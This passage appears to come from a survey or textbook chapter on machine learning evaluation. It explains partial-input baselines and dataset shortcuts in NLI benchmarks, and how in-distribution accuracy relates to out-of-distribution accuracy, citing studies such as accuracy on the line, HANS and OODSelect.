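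### Later datasets

The problem has persisted since it became known. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained stronger models on only one sentence from each pair in ten NLI datasets, several of which postdate the 2018 papers. For the English datasets they used RoBERTa-large, which scored 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI. It scored 48.2% on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a strong model, compared with 33.5% for guessing.

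The ANLI figure is less reassuring next to the full model's score of only 54.0%. The single sentence gave 72% of the full model's margin over guessing on ANLI, compared with 67% on SNLI. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports a starker case. In the second of its three rounds, RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it. A partial-input score therefore needs to be compared with both guessing and the full model.

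Labels are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

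The check also works on multiple-choice tests for current language models. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. It also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, which was built as a corrected subset of an older benchmark with such shortcuts.

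### Removing words from the test

Another version of the check corrupts the test examples without changing the model. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all words of one class, such as nouns or verbs, from NLI examples, or shuffled the word order, and then had trained models predict the labels. Without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". In earlier work of this kind, human readers found many such examples difficult or impossible to label.

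They tested eight large language models, four that they ran themselves and four hosted ones that they queried through a cloud service, and several encoders, which are smaller networks such as RoBERTa that developers fine-tune for one task. Because the systems start from different accuracies, they reported the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

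Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores on intact and damaged examples, and $c$ is the score from guessing. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when the nouns were removed. MNLI has three labels, so $c$ is 33.3% and $R$ is 39.5/54.5, or 72%.

Raw accuracy can mislead because a damaged input may push a model towards one answer. With nouns removed from the MNLI examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of them the same label and kept only 22% of its performance by raw accuracy. Where a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest-scoring answer. This correction requires no labelled data, and it raised the share of performance DeepSeek kept to 49%.

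When the nouns were removed, every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Shuffling the words had a similar effect. The four language models that the researchers ran themselves kept 32–52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any round of ANLI. Size made little difference. Two OLMo 3 models trained on the same data, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI without nouns.

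### Memorisation or shortcuts

A model could stay accurate on MNLI after all nouns are removed for two plausible reasons. MNLI has been on the web for years, so the test examples may have been in the model's training data (contamination), and the model may have memorised them well enough to label them correctly even with words missing. Alternatively, the remaining words may include shortcuts such as "not" and "never". If memorisation is responsible, removing words should reduce accuracy less on text the model was trained on than on new text. If shortcuts are responsible, the examples the model still gets right should be those that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve, and the model should no longer do better on them once the shortcut words are also removed.

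Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination in three ways. They asked a model to fill in a masked word, measured the probability a model gave to the rarest tokens in each example, and searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo version for exact 13-word sequences. None of the three singled out MNLI. The search found 72% and 71% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MNLI's, so the models had probably seen more of the text from ANLI, the benchmark on which they did worse. They then compared the examples whose premises appeared in the data with the rest. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a statistically significant difference, against about 4 expected by chance, and those 7 differences were not all in the same direction.

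The results fit the shortcut prediction better. A simple hypothesis-only classifier got 54.3% of MNLI right, and the three models that held up best on MNLI lost less accuracy on these easy examples than on the others. For the larger OLMo model, the drop was 7.5 points smaller without nouns and 10.2 points smaller with the words shuffled. But when only nouns and verbs remained, which removed negations and other function words, the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy examples than on the others.

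RTE, an NLI dataset from the 2000s, only partly fits this pattern. It has been public for longer than MNLI, but a classifier that sees only the hypothesis does worse than guessing on it. When nouns were removed, every system kept less of its performance on RTE than on MNLI, but when verbs were removed, six of the nine systems kept more on RTE.

### 368 new examples

The most direct test used examples that no model could have memorised. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and sample pairs and the other excluding the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept only the pairs on which everyone agreed, which left 168 in MNLI style, 148 without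 the cues, and 52 taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs and 41.9% on the pairs without the cues.

The table gives the percentage of above-chance performance each system kept.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
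|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
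| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style examples than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, the reverse was true for all seven models tested. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because these examples did not exist when the models were trained.

Each comparison has only about 150 examples per group, so DeepSeek's difference of 4 points without nouns could easily be chance. The eight models' agreement is also weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations, because they all answered the same questions. The two styles differ in more than cues. For instance, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, so they may keep more content when only nouns and verbs remain. But the reversal also appeared among the easy and hard examples of MNLI itself, and the two experiments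 together make the shortcut explanation more convincing than either would alone.

### Results that do not fit

The hosted models did not show the easy-example advantage on MNLI, apart from DeepSeek when the premise was missing. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy examples than on the others, the opposite of the prediction. The same models showed the advantage clearly on the new MNLI-style examples, so they can use the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not settle on an explanation for the discrepancy. The models' training data are secret, so they may have memorised MNLI, and they may also use cues that a simple classifier misses.

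Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was nearly as accurate on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Reasoning could make a model less dependent on incidental patterns in the dataset, but the evidence is one model's raw accuracy on 400 examples per task.

The detailed results contain a third oddity. When the premise was missing but the hypothesis was intact, six language models kept 17–39% of their performance on MNLI and 15–37% on ANLI, and three of the six kept more on ANLI. The hypotheses in ANLI are therefore informative too, at least to a large language model. One possible reason is that many of ANLI's passages come from Wikipedia, and a model may know whether a statement about a Wikipedia subject is true.

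For comparison, the paper uses BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages. A classifier given only the yes/no questions did no better on recent test sets than always guessing the more common answer, so the wording offered no obvious shortcut. Five language models still kept 64–89% of their above-chance ROC AUC without the evidence, most likely because they had learned the answers in training.

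### When the baseline fails

A partial-input baseline that does no better than guessing is often taken as proof that a dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to refute this. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the pair determines the label:

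| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both code words can score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

Real data contain milder versions. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise for 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of other pairs. If the labels are equally common, about 96% of such pairs are entailments, but a model that sees only the hypothesis cannot use this pattern. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had missed. In one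 example it newly got right, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". Children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling, so the model correctly answered "contradiction", although a person given only those two clues would have no basis for that answer.

### When the baseline succeeds

A model can score highly without seeing the premise for more than one reason. Poliak and colleagues' model did very well on a dataset with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can judge true or false. This knowledge of the world will still hold in other data.

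Language models can also infer a missing question from its answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the options and read a sample of the written reasoning. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false options or guessed the question. On the science test ARC, guessed questions matched the real ones 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. The written reasoning passed several checks, but it may not reflect how a model reached its answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses the same idea to screen test items, treating success without the question as less of a problem if the models can work out the question.

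Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate prior knowledge from patterns in a dataset by testing a text-only model before and after it trains on other parts of the same test set. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and rooms in videos, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points without any video. One pattern it could learn is that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, the same training added nothing, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. This suggests that correct answers without images on MMMU come mostly from what models already know, rather than from a shortcut learned from the text, as on VSI-Bench.

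A model trained on the full input may not depend on a shortcut, even when the dataset clearly has one. The eight language models scored 93–98% on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new cue-free examples, which had no words removed, so they can evidently draw the inference without a cue. The noun-removal results are consistent with this, because a model may rely on "not" and "never" only when little else remains.

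Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a RoBERTa model ignored the premise. They chose SNLI examples likely to contain shortcuts and rewrote the premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that ignored the premise would have given the same answer as before. RoBERTa gave the new correct label in 76–90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

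Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a cruder test, with less reassuring results. They took examples that a model had labeled entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with a random one, and counted how often the prediction changed, as it should when the sentences are unrelated. Models trained on MNLI changed their prediction only 47–82% of the time, while models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. A partial-input baseline does very well on both datasets, so its score was a poor predictor of how the full models behaved.

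A model that only checks for shared words would pass the swap test, because randomly paired sentences share few. But the test can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Elazar and colleagues retrained one MNLI model, T5-large, with randomly paired sentences added to its training data as neutral examples. The share of predictions that changed when the premise changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on MNLI's own development set stayed at 89.3%.

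## Whether a better in-distribution score predicts better results elsewhere

In image classification, where researchers have studied this most, the model with the highest ID accuracy often also does best on other data. This matters to people choosing a model, who usually see a range of ID accuracies. Comparing Elazar and colleagues' two versions of T5-large doesn't test this, because both had the same accuracy on MNLI, though they responded very differently when the premise changed.

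### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested them on held-out examples from that dataset and on the second, and plotted each model's two scores as a point. On most pairs the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

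The line is straight only after a rescaling of both accuracies:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})+b$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Its inverse, the probit function, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Each pair of datasets needs its own fitted slope $a$ and offset $b$. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

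| Training data | Test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, new photos collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but photos from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photos of many kinds of object) | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
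| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The results in the last row barely follow a line, but those in the other rows follow one closely. On CIFAR-10.2, training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing the settings moved models along the line but not off it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. For language, Miller and colleagues point to an earlier re-creation of the test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, where different models' scores also followed a line.

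### Predicting the ranking and predicting the drop

"ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy" can mean that it predicts which model will do best or how much accuracy a model will lose. If the line relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy for a new source has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, models on that line will rank in the same order on both, but each will be less accurate on the new source.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
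|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 93.3% | 84.1% | 9.2 |
| 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |

The models rank the same in both columns, as they would for any line with a positive slope. The size of the drop depends on the slope and offset, which are estimated by testing several models on labeled examples from the new source. With an offset of −1, the best model would fall to 84.1%, and the fit could be just as tight. A high $R^2$ therefore supports choosing the model with the best ID score, but it gives no reason to expect that score to be the same on data from the new source.

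Older theory only proved a limit on how much a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can differ, based on a measure of the distance between the two distributions. When the distributions are far apart, such a limit allows almost any out-of-distribution accuracy and can't be used to rank models.

Even the ranking by ID accuracy reliably predicts the OOD ranking only when the models' ID accuracies are far enough apart. Suppose the slope is 1, the models' rescaled OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and $R^2$ is 0.99. The typical distance from the line is then 0.05 on the rescaled axis, or about 1.2 percentage points for a model near 84%. Two models half a point apart in ID accuracy could easily have the opposite order in OOD accuracy. Among similar models, whose predicted OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the rescaled axis, the same scatter gives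 an $R^2$ of only 0.5.

### Effective robustness

A line also gives a baseline for methods meant to make models robust. A method that raises ID accuracy should also raise OOD accuracy, simply by moving the model along the line. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore defined effective robustness as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

On the line above, a model with 93.3% ID accuracy should get 84.1% on the new source. If it gets 88%, its effective robustness is 3.9 points. A second model with 97.7% ID accuracy should get 93.3%. If it gets 92%, its effective robustness is −1.3 points, but it is still the better choice for the new source because 92% is higher than 88%.

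A model's effective robustness can increase when the model gets worse. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can move it above the line. If guesses replace half the answers of the model with accuracies of 97.7% ID and 93.3% OOD on a ten-class task, its accuracies fall to 53.9% and 51.7%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of about 34%, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 17 points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies and showing the model on a scatter plot with others.

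Pretraining on other data sometimes raises out-of-distribution accuracy above what the line predicts. On the wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may help with unfamiliar camera positions. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, pretrained models that were then fine-tuned reached higher accuracies but stayed on the original line. ImageNet models never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than the line predicted, so part of the usual drop probably comes from fitting the training source too closely.

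### Why a line appears, and where it did not

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line can be derived. Two equally common classes have their centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with normal noise of spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$, scaled to length 1, has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, so its rescaled accuracy is just $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$. Now let the data change: the centre shrinks or grows by a factor $\alpha$ and moves a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and the noise changes by a factor $\gamma$. The rescaled accuracy becomes

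$$\frac{\theta\cdot(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma}=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term is small when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$.

This argument holds only if the direction of the change is unrelated to what the models learned. An adversary who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts some much more than others, and the line disappears. A shortcut that reverses should have a similar effect, because the data then move along a direction that some models use more than others.

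The simple model also predicts a weaker correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy when noise varies in different directions from the original data. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. $R^2$ was 0.44 with noise of equal strength in every direction, compared with 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the images.

The most worrying exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

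### One hundred copies of BERT

Language models with equal ID scores can differ just as much out of distribution. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, the encoder on which RoBERTa is based, 100 times on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

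McCoy and colleagues' copies of the model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. They then tested the copies on HANS, a challenge set that tests whether models rely on word overlap and similar cues. Some HANS examples swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing gets 50%. On another kind of example, with a prepositional phrase in the premise, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

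The copies did consistently badly on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail that the senators helped the managers. None got more than 4% right. Average accuracy on the subject-object swaps was 19%, so most copies had a strong tendency to answer "entailment" when the two sentences used the same words. Random details of training determined how far each copy overcame that tendency.

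D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification. Many different rules are consistent with the training data and the ID score, and nothing in the training procedure reliably selects the one the developers want. Rules A and B for the cow and camel photos are an extreme case.

The BERT result is consistent with accuracy on the line. All 100 copies fall within a range of 0.05 on the rescaled ID axis, so even a line that fit well would predict almost the same OOD accuracy for all of them, and nearly all the variation between copies would be scatter around it. The result does show that one copy's HANS score shouldn't be treated as a property of BERT or of the training method. McCoy and colleagues recommend training several copies before drawing conclusions about either.

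### How much of the variation is real

Some differences in test score between training runs are due to chance in which examples the test set contains. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. After full-length training, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Jordan then split the test set in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so their seeds had not produced better models.

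To separate luck from real differences, Jordan estimates how much the accuracies would vary if a run's errors on different examples were independent, and subtracts that from the observed variance. With $n$ test examples and $\varepsilon_i$ for the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong, the estimated variance in true error is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{test error})-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

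The observed standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 0.149 points, but the estimate for the true one was only 0.033.

The same reasoning applies to the BERT copies. Two copies disagreed on 6.9% of MNLI examples, so independent errors would give their accuracies a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. We would then expect a hundred equally good copies to span up to about 0.9 points, and the observed range was 1.2. Chance could therefore explain most of the spread on MNLI, but not the spread on the subject-object swaps, where the standard deviation was 17 points and independent errors would give at most 5 even with only 100 examples.

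Jordan found that real variation between networks grows when the test data differ from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a broad collection of drawings. The second figure is more than seven times the first but still much smaller than the differences on HANS. The subject-object swaps in HANS test a single ability, whereas the ImageNet-Sketch score averages over many.

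ID scores can also vary because some training runs produce better models than others. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Rerunning the larger model and keeping the best result therefore makes sense, but doing the same with the smaller one mostly selects a lucky score.

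Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for a better way than ID accuracy to tell such models apart. They measured the geometry of a network's internal representations, using only ID data. Among public ImageNet models that come with an older and a newer set of weights, the newer weights always have higher ID accuracy. For some of these models, these measurements predicted that the older weights would do better on new tasks, and they did. But "OOD" in this study means entirely new classes, with a new final layer trained to recognise them, so the result doesn't directly apply to the same task on data from a new source.

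### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

The ID score is uninformative about OOD performance when the two are uncorrelated, and misleading when they are inversely correlated, because the model with the best ID score is then one of the worst on the new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that inverse correlations occur in several real datasets as well as in theory.

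Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one set of conditions in which models with higher ID accuracy can have lower OOD accuracy. They labelled handwritten digits by whether the number was below five, flipped some of the labels at random, and coloured each digit so that the colour partly predicted the label. Then they trained small networks until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

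The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images, where the geographic region was the shortcut.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Positive |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Noise added with probability 0.5 | No | Positive, but weaker |

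The shortcut alone was therefore not enough to reverse the line, and neither was noise that the networks did not memorise.

Memorising a wrong label means using features that have nothing to do with the right answer, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each one may have little influence on ID examples, but a change in the data can move many of them at once. For a linear classifier, they prove that such a change flips an example from positive to negative with probability at least

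$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and their weights lie between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The change pushes against those weights by $\gamma$ on average, with a random spread of $\sigma$, and $C$ is the classifier's highest score on any ID example. The result holds when $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma m$. With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=20$, the guaranteed probability is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100.

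More data can make this worse. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise, and in Sanyal and colleagues' simulations it led to higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. However, their noise levels were high, and stopping training early restored the positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy on the satellite images, so a developer who knows the labels are noisy has some protection.

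### Test sets that leave the shortcut alone

A benchmark can also show accuracy on the line because the shortcut still works on its test data. Suppose a rule based on the animal's shape is right on 90% of photos everywhere, while a rule based on the background is right on 95% of the training photos. Each model in a group applies the background rule to some randomly chosen share of photos and the shape rule to the rest. The models could be tested in a region where the background rule is right on 92% of photos, or in one where it is right on only half.

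| Share of photos judged by background | ID accuracy | Background fits 92% | Background fits 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 91% | 70% |
| 100% | 95% | 92% | 50% |

The models that rely most on the background have the best ID and OOD accuracy in the first region, but the worst OOD accuracy in the second. A researcher who tested only in the first region would find accuracy on the line and might conclude that shortcuts do little harm.

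Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks fail to reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. They derive the conditions a test must meet to reveal this, and show that accuracy on the line disappears in tests that meet them. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives the condition roughly: the shortcut's link to the label must reverse in the OOD data, or become weak enough relative to the noise. When the researchers checked leading OOD datasets, most still showed accuracy on the line.

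They call such datasets misspecified, which is fair for a test meant to detect shortcuts. But a benchmark where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy follow a line can still measure how well models perform under the change it contains, such as new camera positions. It is the right benchmark for a user who expects that change.

The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good shortcut test either. Memorised label noise can remove or reverse the line, and so can added image noise, as the CIFAR-10 experiment showed. Determining whether a benchmark tests a particular shortcut requires checking how that shortcut relates to the label in the OOD data.

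Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing on another hospital's X-rays would not expose this problem if most of that hospital's collapsed-lung patients had also been treated.

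### Searching for examples where the trend reverses

Even when the full OOD set shows a positive trend, the trend may reverse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to look for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. Each example $j$ then gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

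$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second keeps the number of selected examples close to a target $S$. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

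| Task | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, first OOD hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Tumour tissue, second OOD hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photos | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

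Only the chest X-rays exceed half. For them, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The researchers count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, a much looser standard than Miller and colleagues' fits. Even a correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.74.

### Could the search create the pattern?

Selecting test examples by which models got them right can reverse the models' ranking, even if the selected examples have nothing else in common. Suppose one model is right on 80% of 1,000 examples and another on 70%, with independent errors. Only the better model is right on 240 of the examples. Removing those leaves 760, of which the better model gets 560 right (74%) and the worse one 700 (92%). Selection alone has reversed the ranking on more than three quarters of the data, so a subset's large size is not evidence that the reversal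 has any other cause.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by choosing the examples with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. If the selection had only exploited the first group's accidental errors, the correlation in the second group should be positive, as usual. It remained negative, though more weakly in the X-ray test where the two groups had different architectures.

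Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect does more than collect difficult cases. Rank correlations gave similar results, so a few unusual models are unlikely to be the cause. OODSelect's subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

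These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of particular models, but they are weaker evidence that shortcuts cause it. Suppose the new hospital's doctors label some borderline X-rays differently from doctors at the training hospitals. A model that has learned the training hospitals' conventions more accurately would then score higher on ID data and lower on those X-rays, without using any shortcut. The check with difficult examples doesn't rule this out, because the disputed X-rays may not be the ones that nearly every model gets wrong.

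The researchers didn't find a reliable description of what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, some conditions of the lining around the lungs were more frequent than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the mix of sex and race differed too. For the photo datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe the difference and got suggestions such as frost, motion blur and extreme weather, but the method didn't give consistent results. A hospital therefore can't tell whether its own patients resemble the subset on which the ranking reverses.

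In the conference version of the paper's abstract, the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, which is suitably more cautious than the preprint's "is often". The subsets still show that a model can be the best choice on average for a new hospital but a poor choice for many of its patients.

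## Testing on data sources left out of training

The most direct way to get an OOD test is to hold out data from training by source instead of at random. For example, a developer with scans from five hospitals can train on four and test on the fifth.

### What to hold out

Holding out a whole data source changes more features of the text at once than other out-of-distribution tests do. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on SST-2, a set of short film reviews by experts, and tested them on IMDb, which has longer reviews by ordinary viewers. A high score on IMDb is evidence that a model can handle the new writers, lengths and vocabulary together, but a low score doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

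Holding out a topic is a milder test than holding out a source. Hendrycks and colleagues also split restaurant reviews by cuisine and product reviews by category, and the accuracy of pretrained models hardly changed. But reviews of Chinese and Italian restaurants come from the same website, so a shortcut created by how that website collects reviews would work on both. MNLI's genres also share a collection process, which is why hypothesis-only classifiers did almost as well on its new genres as on its familiar ones.

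Training on earlier data and testing on later data imitates deployment, though the result covers only the changes that happened in that period. Holding out a population, such as a country or a group of users, shows whether a model works for people who were not in its training data, but the result applies only to the populations tested.

These changes can interact. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2013 as part of *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for OOD testing.

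| Test images | Average accuracy | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 59.7% | 69.1% |
| 2016–2018 | 53.0% | 32.3% |

Africa was one of the two best regions within the training period, and average accuracy fell by less than seven points over time. The 37-point loss in Africa appears only when the test separates results by both period and region.

### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

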